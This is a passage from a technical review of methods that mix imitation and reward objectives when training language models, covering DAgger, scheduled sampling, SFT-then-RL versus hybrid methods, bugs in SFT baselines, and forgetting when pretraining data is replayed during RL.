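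Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the learners produced during training imitates the expert well in the situations its own actions lead to. The proof assumes that the training method's average loss approaches that of the best single learner in hindsight, and that this best learner imitates the expert well on all the collected data.

DAgger's guarantee limits how many errors the learner makes but doesn't determine which learner the process finds. Two runs with different schedules could both satisfy it and behave differently wherever the expert's answers leave room for choice. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the last learner is the good one or that any learner will outperform the expert. DAgger anneals only the expert's control over which situations the learner trains on. The loss always compares the learner's answer with the expert's, so the type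 of objective never changes.

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) addressed the same problem in text generation. A network normally learns to predict each word from the correct previous words, but in use it has only its own. Scheduled sampling replaces more and more of the correct previous words with the network's own as training goes on. Bengio and colleagues reported significant improvements on several tasks and used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning challenge.

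Unlike DAgger, scheduled sampling does not provide a new target when the context changes. The network receives its own previous word as input but still has to predict the next word of the original sentence. Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the limiting objective therefore has the wrong optimum.

A tiny dataset makes the problem visible. Suppose half the training strings are "aa" and half are "bb". Let $\epsilon$ be the probability of keeping the correct first letter, which the schedule lowers from 1 to 0. For strings of two letters, Huszár's objective is

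$$\mathrm{KL}[P_1\|Q_1] + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}[P_{2|z}\|Q_{2|z}] + (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}[P_2\|Q_{2|z}].$$

$P$ is the data's distribution and $Q$ is the model's. Subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the first and second letters, and $2|z$ refers to the second letter when the first is $z$. In the last term, the model has generated the first letter itself, so that letter carries no information about the second letter of the training string. If the string is "aa" and the model has written "b", the model is still trained to write "a" next.

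In this example, the objective is lowest when the model repeats its first letter with probability $(1+\epsilon)/2$. At $\epsilon = 1$ it always repeats the letter, which matches the data. At $\epsilon = \tfrac12$ a quarter of its output is "ab" or "ba", which never occur in the data. At $\epsilon = 0$ half of its output is, and the model writes all four strings equally often. Huszár points out that a network could reach the optimum at $\epsilon = 0$ by using its memory only to count positions, ignoring what it had written.

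He guesses that scheduled sampling worked because training stopped before convergence, and that early stopping, random restarts, the model's structure and the annealing schedule together happened to produce an improvement. If so, the method succeeded because its runs didn't reach the limit of their schedule. Showing that a scheme approaches some objective in the limit therefore doesn't help until someone has also checked that objective's optimum.

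*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) introduced MIXER, an early method for moving from imitation to reward. It first trains on whole sequences by imitation, then trains the last few words with reward, and gradually extends the reward-trained part back to the beginning.

### How current methods combine the two losses

The simplest hybrid for language models maximises a weighted sum of reward and imitation. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, and Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, describe several more elaborate ones:

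| Method | How imitation enters |
|---|---|
| Fixed sum | With constant weight throughout |
| SRFT | With a weight that depends on how uncertain the model's predictions are |
| CHORD | With an overall weight that changes during training, and separate weights for individual tokens |
| HPT | Only on prompts where every attempt fails, with GRPO on the rest |
| ReLIFT | In SFT phases on unsolved problems, between phases of RL |
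| LUFFY | As expert answers added to the groups that GRPO compares |
| Prefix-RFT | As the opening of an expert answer, which the model then continues |
| TSRL | Only on prompts where every attempt fails, with a weight that falls linearly to zero |

Of these, TSRL is the clearest case of an annealed objective because its schedule guarantees a final phase without imitation. In HPT, imitation fades as the model improves but continues on every prompt the model still can't solve, so it may never stop completely. Hubinger's idea of letting debates end on their own has the same weakness.

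Li and colleagues keep the weight on imitating a teacher model constant and raise the reward weight as $\rho(t) = \rho_0(1+\alpha t)$. They write that the method approaches pure RL as this weight goes to infinity, but they offer no experiments. Dividing their objective by $\rho(t)$ turns it into reward with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda(t) = 1/\rho(t)$. That weight falls roughly as $1/t$, which in the convex theory is slow enough for the auxiliary objective to determine which optimum is reached. If language models behave similarly, the trained model would keep the teacher's preferences among equally rewarded answers and could differ from one trained on reward alone.

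### An annealed run compared with a pure-reward run

Fu and colleagues compare TSRL directly with reward-only training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model as an agent in ALFWorld, a simulation where it does household tasks through text commands, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where it searches for a suitable product. Each run lasted 150 steps. The imitation weight fell from 1 to 0 over the first 100 steps, so the last 50 used only reward and a small KL penalty.

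| Training | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 74.4% | 64.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 76.6% | 65.8% |
| Constant imitation weight of 1 | 63.5% | 52.8% |
| Constant imitation weight of 0.1 | 69.8% | 57.2% |
| Annealed over 25 steps | 76.4% | 61.2% |
| Annealed over 50 steps | 78.2% | 60.6% |
| Annealed over 100 steps | 80.9% | 69.3% |

The standard annealed run finished 6.5 and 5.0 points above the pure-reward run. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the gaps were 3.6 and 5.6 points. The two constant mixtures did worse than reward alone, so the gain here required annealing.

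The endpoints clearly differ, but this may be because the annealed run learned faster. It had demonstrations that the pure-reward run lacked, and 150 steps may not have been enough for the pure-reward run to catch up. Continuing both runs on reward until neither improved would show whether the gap closes.

The results for the faster schedules are hard to explain. On WebShop, models annealed over 25 or 50 steps scored below the pure-reward run, despite at least 100 further steps on reward alone. The 50-step schedule scored 8.7 points lower on WebShop than the 100-step one, although Fu and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The main results are averages over three seeds, and without the spread between seeds we can't tell how much of this pattern is noise.

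Results on a harder task fit the exploration argument better. Fu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require long web searches. On the English test, BrowseComp, the original model succeeded 0.6% of the time, so most groups of eight attempts would have contained no success. Reward-only training raised the score to 6.7%, TSRL to 13.4%, and SFT followed by RL to 14.5%. On the Chinese version, where the original model scored 6.5%, the same three methods reached 28.8%, 33.7% and 35.2%.

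### Equal accuracy, different behaviour elsewhere

Chen and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics and compared a wider range of schedules. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 32.2% | 21.8% | 42.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 32.2% | 18.9% | 45.5% |
| Fixed sum | 29.4% | 20.0% | 40.1% |
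| SRFT | 31.1% | 19.0% | 39.8% |
| CHORD | 32.5% | 20.8% | 45.9% |

An SFT phase before RL made no difference to the average score on one model, lowered it on another and raised it on the third. Small gaps mean little here because one of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on that test raises the overall average by about 0.7 points.

The tie on Qwen2.5-3B is more revealing than the gaps. Chen and colleagues also tested that model on programming and graduate-level science questions, without any further training:

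| Training | Mathematics | Programming and science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 32.6% |
| SFT | 27.9% | 21.2% |
| Reward alone | 32.2% | 35.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 32.2% | 24.8% |

Training on reward alone slightly improved performance outside mathematics, while SFT reduced it by 11.4 points and the later RL phase recovered only 3.6 of them. The two runs both ended on reward and had the same average score on the target task, but their scores outside mathematics differed by 10.6 points. This is the strongest evidence of path dependence among the post-training results here.

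However, this evidence comes from one small model, with two passes through the RL data and no reported repeats with other seeds. The two runs may also have ended with slightly different loss functions, because RL usually penalises distance from the model that started the RL stage, which would be the SFT model in one run and the original model in the other. The penalty's weight was only 0.0001, so this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten points. A longer RL phase might have narrowed the gap.

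Hu and colleagues survey work with similar results. RL can partly repair the off-distribution damage that SFT causes, but not completely once SFT has badly overfitted. Generalisation after RL also depends on the content of the SFT data. In synthetic reasoning tasks, models generalised well after RL if they had first learned separate basic skills, but poorly if they had first imitated complete solutions.

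Fu and colleagues found that imitation need not cause such damage. They took an agent trained on WebShop and continued training it on ALFWorld:

| Second stage of training | ALFWorld (new task) | WebShop (old task) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 84.3% | 58.7% |
| Reward plus 0.1 times imitation | 82.3% | 58.7% |
| TSRL | 85.2% | 68.3% |

TSRL learned the new task as well as SFT followed by GRPO did, without losing the old one. It used demonstrations only where the model had failed and phased them out, so either feature could explain the result. Fu and colleagues support the method with a theorem showing that the upper limit on forgetting is lower when the imitation updates are smaller in total. This doesn't prove that a run forgets less, so the claim depends on the experiments.

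### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

Many papers report that mixing imitation and reward beats SFT followed by RL. But Limozin and colleagues found that several of these papers had compared their methods with faulty SFT runs.

The first bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch is too big for memory, software splits it into small pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimiser and silently dropped the rest. The bug dated from September 2024 and affected several popular training tools built on the library.

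The second bug was that the software averaged the loss within each piece of the batch and then averaged the results, whereas SFT should average over all the batch's answer tokens together. If one piece has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B over six tests. Fixing only the averaging raised the SFT model's score from 48.3 to 49.1, fixing only the optimiser raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. An independent implementation scored 53.8. The hybrid methods ran on verl, software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug weakened only the baselines.

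With a sound SFT stage, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, 3.8 points above the best hybrid. On Llama-3.1-8B it averaged 43.7 on five tests, 22.2 points above the best hybrid. Neither margin comes from a side-by-side experiment:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Source of the hybrid's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 | – |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 14.4 | Rerun, one seed |
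| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 | Rerun, one seed |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 | Quoted |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 | Quoted |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 | Quoted |

The best hybrids are SRFT on Qwen and HPT on Llama, but Limozin and colleagues took both scores from the original papers. The quoted Llama results also used a different prompt format. On Qwen, LUFFY scored 3.8 points lower in the rerun than originally reported, which shows how much results can shift between set-ups. The 3.8-point margin over SRFT is therefore uncertain, but the much larger gap on Llama would be hard to explain by differences in set-up.

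The bugs are only part of the explanation. SRFT's baseline was weak because its SFT stage used a learning rate ten times lower than the others. When Limozin and colleagues copied those settings, the SFT model's score fell from 53.8 to 48.3. Outside mathematics, SRFT still scored higher than SFT followed by RL, at 62.5 versus 59.9.

Extra compute doesn't explain the two-stage method's advantage. A shortened version with 50 RL steps instead of 500 still averaged 55.6 on Qwen while using about 55% of LUFFY's compute and 41% of ReLIFT's.

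The training curves support the exploration explanation. After SFT, the Llama model earned about 60% of the available reward at the start of RL and kept improving. LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. Limozin and colleagues accept that the hybrids might eventually reach similar scores. They leave open whether a hybrid stage would help after proper SFT, since none of the papers they examined tried it.

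Their study doesn't include a run on reward alone, so it can't measure how much an imitation phase changes where reward training ends up. The methods also finish on different losses, so the gap between them could come from the final loss as well as from the path training took. SFT followed by RL ends on reward, whereas LUFFY, for example, keeps learning from expert answers until the end.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues respond to this criticism, but their results are relevant to it because both groups trained with verl or software based on verl. Fu and colleagues found that TSRL beat SFT followed by RL in both simulated environments. Chen and colleagues found that SFT followed by RL did much better than SRFT on Qwen3-8B, matched it on Llama-3.2-3B, and performed about as well as CHORD on the two Qwen models. Their method, BRIDGE, trains a small additional module so that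 imitation helps increase the reward, and it beat SFT followed by RL by 3.8 to 5.8 points on all three models.

These comparisons may still have weak SFT stages. verl had the averaging bug until November 2025. Chen and colleagues list a single learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a hundredth of the rate that worked best for SFT in Limozin and colleagues' experiments. If they also used it for SFT, their two-stage baseline may have been undertrained. Hybrids have therefore not been shown to be worse in general than SFT followed by RL, though many of the published claims that they are better are also unproven.

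### Preference training and SFT in sequence

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that training in sequence is worse than training on both objectives together. Their preference objective is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses fixed pairs of answers and raises the probability of the one people preferred relative to the other. The model doesn't write any answers during training, so the exploration problem doesn't arise.

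They judge a model by a weighted mixture of the two losses:

$$G_w(\theta) = w f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-w) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - \min_{\theta'}\big[w f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta') + (1-w) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\big].$$

They prove that when DPO is followed by an equally long SFT stage, there are datasets for which $G_w$ stays above a positive constant for every $w$ strictly between 0 and 1, however long the two stages are. The model is a softmax over scores that are linear in its parameters, with bounded features, which would describe a language model in which only the output layer is trained. The theorem doesn't establish that such a gap occurs on every dataset, or on typical ones.

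The proof uses a single parameter and two opposed losses, which simplify to

$$f_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\big(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\big), \qquad f_{\text{SFT}} = \log\!\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big).$$

The DPO loss always pushes $\theta$ down, while the SFT loss pushes it up, and their equal mixture is lowest at $\theta = -5$. A long DPO stage takes $\theta$ below −10, and the SFT stage then brings it back past 0, where the mixed loss is at least 0.25 above its minimum. If each step instead uses one loss chosen at random, with probabilities $w$ and $1-w$, the mixed loss approaches its minimum at a rate of order $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps.

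This gap comes from forgetting the first objective rather than from path dependence. Wherever the DPO stage ends, the SFT loss pushes $\theta$ back up, and a long enough SFT stage overcomes any earlier push in the other direction. The sequential run therefore scores badly on $G_w$, which still includes the DPO objective after training has dropped it.

Fernando and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a standard set of human preferences and a set of example answers written by GPT-4. Another language model then compared each trained model's answers with a set of baseline answers. Models trained on one objective and then the other won 57% to 66% of the time, depending on how the training steps were divided between the two. Models trained on a fixed mixture won 82% to 88% of the time, and those trained with two methods that alternated between the objectives won 84% to 88%. All the models scored between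 72% and 76% on a general knowledge test.

Limozin and colleagues' finding that training in sequence works best doesn't contradict Fernando and colleagues' result, because the two groups measure different things. Fernando and colleagues penalise a model for getting worse at its first objective, whereas Limozin and colleagues measure only final accuracy. In the Limozin experiments, for example, the average answer of the SFT-trained Qwen model shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 during RL. The model was probably getting worse at imitating the long demonstrations, but its accuracy rose. Early imitation also helps RL by making correct answers common enough to reward, but DPO on fixed pairs doesn't get this benefit.

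Most of the hybrids move from imitation to reward, but Hubinger's scheme does the reverse. The closest match to his order is a test by Fernando and colleagues, who trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO first and SFT last. The resulting models were still biased towards the SFT objective even when the DPO stage was five times as long. Ending with imitation can evidently undo much of the preference training, at least as measured by the losses. But those losses would not reveal a habit that the SFT examples never trigger, like the box-following that survived fine-tuning in Lubana and colleagues' image classifiers.

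## Keeping pretraining data in the mix during reinforcement learning

Imitation can also protect skills a model already has. Developers continue to train the model on pretraining or midtraining text while it learns from reward. Reward is the target objective, and likelihood on the earlier text is the auxiliary. The closest available test of annealing that text away compared a run that dropped it halfway through with a run that never had it. The two runs reached the same accuracy in mathematics but differed clearly on other skills.

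### InstructGPT's permanent mixture

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on human-written answers and then applied RL from human feedback. Their RL algorithm was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which limits how far each update can move the model. RL made the model better at following instructions but worse on several standard tests, a cost they call an alignment tax. To reduce it, they maximised

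$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

The first expectation contains the reward and a KL penalty, weighted by $\beta = 0.02$, for moving away from the SFT model. The last term is the log-likelihood of pretraining text, weighted by $\gamma = 27.8$. The terms are in different units, so the coefficients don't show the terms' relative influence. Training used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time.

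The results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters and a few worked examples in each prompt, were as follows:

| Test | GPT-3 | RL without pretraining text | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

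Mixing in pretraining data reversed most of the losses, and human raters liked the answers about as much as before. Even the RL runs without pretraining text started from SFT models trained on 10% pretraining data, so their earlier training had included some replay.

Increasing the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining data. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and used the pretrained model as the reference. The reward fell sharply, and scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, probably because the KL term compares the two models only on answers to the RL prompts. It doesn't directly measure changes in reading comprehension or translation, whereas the pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

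InstructGPT is a permanent mixture, because $\gamma$ stays constant until training stops. Its optimum is therefore that of the blend rather than the reward alone. The two optima differed, since raising $\gamma$ lowered the reward. The pretraining text also brought back some unwanted behaviour. On a test of common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 19% of the time. RL alone raised this to 52%, but RL with pretraining text raised it to only 29%. At 175 billion parameters the gap was much smaller, with 75% for RL alone and 69% for RL with pretraining text.

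Ouyang and colleagues kept $\gamma$ constant, so their results can't show whether the protected skills would survive a final phase without pretraining text. Even the constant mixture didn't protect those skills completely. When they doubled the length of RL for the small model, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's but gradually fell to slightly below.

### Reinforcement learning as likelihood fitting

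InstructGPT sums two different kinds of loss, one for RL and one for pretraining text. Song and colleagues show that some RL updates are a form of imitation, and so treat pretraining text and the model's own answers as two data sources under one loss.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ correctly, and let $\pi^+$ be its distribution over answers once the wrong ones are excluded. Writing $p(x)$ as the sum of $\pi(y|x)$ over correct answers, differentiating and dividing by $p(x)$ gives

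$$\nabla\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^+}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is exactly the update for imitating example answers, with the model's own correct answers as the examples. An existing algorithm, MaxRL, uses this update. In the experiments, the model writes 16 answers to a prompt. Each correct answer has a weight of 16 divided by the number of correct answers, and wrong answers have a weight of zero.

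Ordinary reward training follows the gradient of $p(x)$, which is $p(x)$ times the gradient above, so the two methods push the model in the same direction on a single prompt. But they weight prompts differently. Ordinary reward training gives a prompt the model solves 1% of the time one-fiftieth of the weight of a prompt it solves half the time. MaxRL would remove this imbalance with unlimited samples. With 16 answers per prompt, the model still can't learn from correct answers it never writes, so a prompt's effective weight is $1-(1-p)^{16}$, which is 15% at a success rate of 1% and 1.6% at a rate of 0.1%.

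With every stage in this form, the usual staged pipeline is just one schedule of data shares among many.

The imitated answers change as the model changes, as in imitative amplification. But when the answers come from the current model, the MaxRL update is still the gradient of a fixed function, the average of $\log p(x)$, so the negative of that average can serve as $L_{\text{target}}$ in the combined loss. Like losses based on other rewards for correctness, it has many minima, so earlier data can influence which one a run approaches.

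The equivalence holds for basic policy-gradient methods, and an extension called TailRL handles graded rewards. The equivalence doesn't generally hold for PPO or GRPO as developers use them, because clipping and other adjustments change the update.

### Four schedules with the same average share

Song and colleagues tested schedules on a 0.76-billion-parameter model that they had pretrained on 355 billion tokens and midtrained on 18 billion. They then trained it with MaxRL on about 12,000 mathematics problems for 12,000 updates, mixing the model's own answers with text from a 240-million-token corpus. The corpus had the same composition as the midtraining data, including web text, mathematics, code and reasoning examples.

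Midtraining text averaged 0.5% of the tokens under each of four schedules. Its share stayed constant, fell linearly from 1% to zero, rose linearly from zero to 1%, or fell from 2% to zero by the halfway point and stayed at zero. A separate run used the same software and starting model but no midtraining text, so its objective was fixed. The learning rate was constant, so learning-rate decay can't explain the differences.

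| Midtraining text during RL | Mathematics | Coding | General knowledge (MMLU) | Change in loss on midtraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before RL | 12.2% | 16.5% | 37.0% | 0 |
| None | 24.8% | 20.3% | 37.1% | +0.074 |
| Constant | 24.3% | 16.5% | 40.0% | −0.087 |
| Falls to zero at the end | 24.7% | 17.8% | 40.0% | −0.083 |
| Rises from zero | 24.0% | 16.3% | 40.2% | −0.087 |
| Falls to zero halfway | 24.8% | 18.9% | 40.1% | −0.063 |

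Mathematics and coding scores are averages of two tests each, with one attempt per problem. Models trained on the four schedules finished within 0.8 points of each other in mathematics, and their chance of solving a mathematics problem at least once in 32 attempts ranged from 68.3% to 68.9%. Coding accuracy varied more, and the schedule that ended halfway did best. That schedule also scored higher than the constant schedule on SciQ, a set of school science questions (64.3% versus 62.0%), but it kept less of the improvement in loss.

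The most informative comparison is between the annealed run whose schedule ended halfway and the reward-only run, which had no midtraining text, because both spent their last 6,000 updates on reward alone. They had equal scores in mathematics, the target, but were clearly different models in other respects. The annealed run scored 64.3% on SciQ, while the reward-only run scored 50.2%. The annealed run was also 3 points ahead on general knowledge and 1.4 points behind in coding, and its loss on midtraining text was 0.137 lower.

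Including an early dose mattered much more than its size. When the share started at 1% instead of 2% and again reached zero halfway, the final SciQ score was 62.9% and the change in loss was −0.050.

The loss figures also show that reward training was undoing some of what the model had learned from the text. The halfway schedule kept the least improvement, and its loss on midtraining text was rising in the second half while its coding accuracy recovered. In the linear example with a line of minima, the effect of a weak auxiliary depends only on its accumulated weight. That weight was nearly the same for all four schedules, so they would have ended in about the same place if training had behaved like the example. On loss and coding accuracy, the halfway schedule was moving towards the reward-only run, and a longer final phase might have narrowed the gaps. The SciQ gain persisted, so any erasure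 there was much slower.

The experiment has other limits. Song and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used for these runs, so the small differences between schedules could be noise. The planned shares were approximate because the software set them from estimated answer lengths, and actual lengths could change during training. The reward-only run did not use the extra corpus, so the annealed run had the advantage of additional data as well as a different schedule.

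The drop in coding accuracy depended partly on what was in the pretraining text. Removing the three main sources of code, about a quarter of the corpus, raised coding accuracy under the constant schedule from 16.5% to 18.7%. Replacing them with verified Python solutions did not help.

### Different histories, identical later training

Song and colleagues then used some of these mathematics models to test whether earlier mixing affects later learning. They trained four models that had used constant shares of 0.5% to 5% for 4,000 RL updates each on Python problems, with no midtraining text. A fifth, staged model had trained on the extra corpus before its mathematics RL instead of during it.

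| Share during mathematics RL | HumanEval+ before and after coding RL | MBPP+ before and after coding RL |
|---|---|---|
| Staged, none during RL | 15.5% → 22.9% | 25.7% → 29.8% |
| 0.5% | 12.0% → 23.7% | 21.1% → 30.3% |
| 1% | 11.7% → 23.7% | 19.3% → 29.9% |
| 2% | 11.6% → 24.1% | 19.2% → 31.8% |
| 5% | 10.9% → 25.0% | 21.0% → 32.7% |

The 5% model began more than 4 points behind the staged model on both tests and finished 2.0 and 2.9 points ahead. The mixed models also kept higher scores on general knowledge and SciQ. In a separate continuation on questions from fields such as physics, business and history, the 2% and 5% models again started behind the staged model and finished ahead in accuracy.

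The comparison with the staged model is confounded because its mathematics RL used fresh answers and subtracted a baseline from the reward, whereas the other models learned from slightly outdated answers without a baseline. Putting the reward-only mathematics model through the same coding RL would have been a better control. The four mixed models shared one procedure, and among them the larger shares mostly led to better final scores. But the gaps are small, as two points on HumanEval+ correspond to about three of its 164 problems.

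A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that identical RL can lead to different places. Song and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on logic puzzles about who lives on which floor of a tower. In the staged runs, they pretrained the model, midtrained it on worked solutions and then gave it 6,000 updates of RL. They varied only the number of passes through the solutions and the peak learning rate of midtraining. The table gives accuracy on puzzles that required new combinations of the demonstrated steps:

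| Passes | Peak learning rate | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 1.2% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 1.9% | 18.8% |

All six runs used the same RL objective, data, settings and number of updates. Their accuracies were within one percentage point of each other before RL, but spanned 12 points afterwards. The model with the highest accuracy before RL had the lowest afterwards. Each final figure is an average over two RL seeds, but both seeds started from the same midtrained model, so some of the differences in the table may be due to chance in midtraining. The runs may also not have converged.

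The staged run with the best final accuracy had largely destroyed the model's general language ability. After two passes at the higher learning rate, its loss on pretraining text had risen from 2.54 to 12.36, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the tokens in its vocabulary (about 10.8). When the researchers instead mixed the worked solutions into the last part of pretraining, this loss stayed at 2.54, even with more than twice as many tokens of solutions. The mixed models scored lower on the puzzles than the best staged run before RL, but the best of them scored higher after RL.

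Eight pairs of runs mixed worked solutions into RL, and one run in each pair also kept pretraining text in the mixture, at about one token for every ten tokens of solutions. The loss on pretraining text stayed between 2.53 and 2.55 in the runs that kept it, and ended between 2.57 and 2.62 in the others. But most of the runs that kept the text solved fewer puzzles, and their scores on general tests changed by less than 0.7 points.

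### KL penalties against earlier data

Song and colleagues repeated InstructGPT's comparison in their mathematics experiments, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference and penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Stronger penalties reduced the damage to the loss on midtraining text, but the strongest also cut mathematics accuracy substantially. No penalty matched the mixtures on mathematics, loss and general knowledge together. But the weaker penalties gave higher coding accuracy than the mixtures, and the strongest gave the highest chance of solving a coding problem at least once in 32 attempts.

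A KL penalty can at best keep the model near its starting point, while fresh midtraining text can teach it something new. Training on the mixtures lowered the loss on midtraining text below its starting value, so part of their advantage came from extra learning rather than from preventing forgetting.

Developers without the original data may be able to generate a replacement. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting during fine-tuning, and that text the model generates itself works as well. A low learning rate also reduces forgetting but needs many more steps, whereas replay makes a higher rate usable. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that replay can also improve performance on the new task.

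Training on the model's own answers, as RL does, may already provide some of this protection. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared RL with SFT on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, using Llama and Qwen models. RL caused less forgetting while matching or exceeding SFT on the new task. They attribute this to training on the model's own answers, and found that the KL penalty wasn't the reason. Even without pretraining data in the mix, RL may therefore erase less of what the model learned from an earlier auxiliary objective than SFT would.

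### Forgetting across published models

Published recipes differ in how much earlier data they retain. InstructGPT's recipe includes pretraining text in both SFT and RL. Song and colleagues describe the usual recent pipeline as a sequence of separate stages, citing DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured how such pipelines affect existing knowledge. They compared almost 30 released models with the checkpoints those models were trained from, using 12 public benchmarks. Average accuracy can hide forgetting because newly correct answers can offset lost ones, so they tracked the share $F$ of questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it.

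Lucky guesses inflate this count on multiple-choice tests. With $k$ options and accuracies $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$, the corrected measure is

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\!\Big(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\Big).$$

The correction is probably too small. Suppose a model reliably gets 60% of the questions right on a four-option test, both before and after training, and guesses the rest. It scores 70% each time, and the formula subtracts 3%. But 10% of its original answers were lucky guesses, and three-quarters of those will be wrong the second time, so guessing alone produces 7.5% apparent forgetting. After the correction, measured forgetting would be 4.5%, when the true figure is zero.

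Even so, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than much of the earlier literature had suggested. Instruction tuning and reasoning training from a base model caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and factual knowledge, while performance on mathematics and logic often improved. Larger models generally forgot less. Further reasoning training of instruction-tuned models had little effect when the dataset was small and mixed effects when it was large. Averaging a model's parameters with those of its earlier checkpoint didn't reliably restore what it had lost.

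Some of the apparent forgetting was a formatting problem. Certain code-trained models put their answers inside Python code or gave a number when the test required a letter. As in Palit and colleagues' experiment with fictitious people, a model can fail a test without having lost the knowledge being tested.

Harmon and colleagues group SFT and RL together because the two had similar effects in their data. The released models also differed in training data, training length and starting point, so this similarity doesn't refute the finding that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. *Retaining by Doing* compared the two methods more directly.

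### What before-and-after comparisons miss

A before-and-after comparison follows only one route, so it can't measure path dependence. The mathematics experiment shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Under the constant 0.5% schedule, coding accuracy was 16.5% before RL and 16.5% after it, which suggests that training had no effect on coding. But the reward-only run rose to 20.3%, so the midtraining text had apparently prevented an improvement of almost 4 points. (The before and after scores match to two decimal places on both coding tests, which is an odd coincidence, but runs with shares of 0.2% and 1% scored 18.7% and 15.5%, so the figure is plausible.)

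When a released model has forgotten little, the cause is unclear for the same reason. Replayed data may have preserved its earlier skills, or the RL stage may have been too short or too gentle to damage them. Distinguishing these explanations requires a run from the same checkpoint with the same RL but no replay.

A fixed-objective run without pretraining is practically impossible. It would have to start RL from random parameters, and the model would almost never write a correct answer for the reward to reinforce. Researchers can test whether replaying earlier data during RL changes the endpoint, but they can't compare a pretrained language model with one that learned the same task from reward alone.
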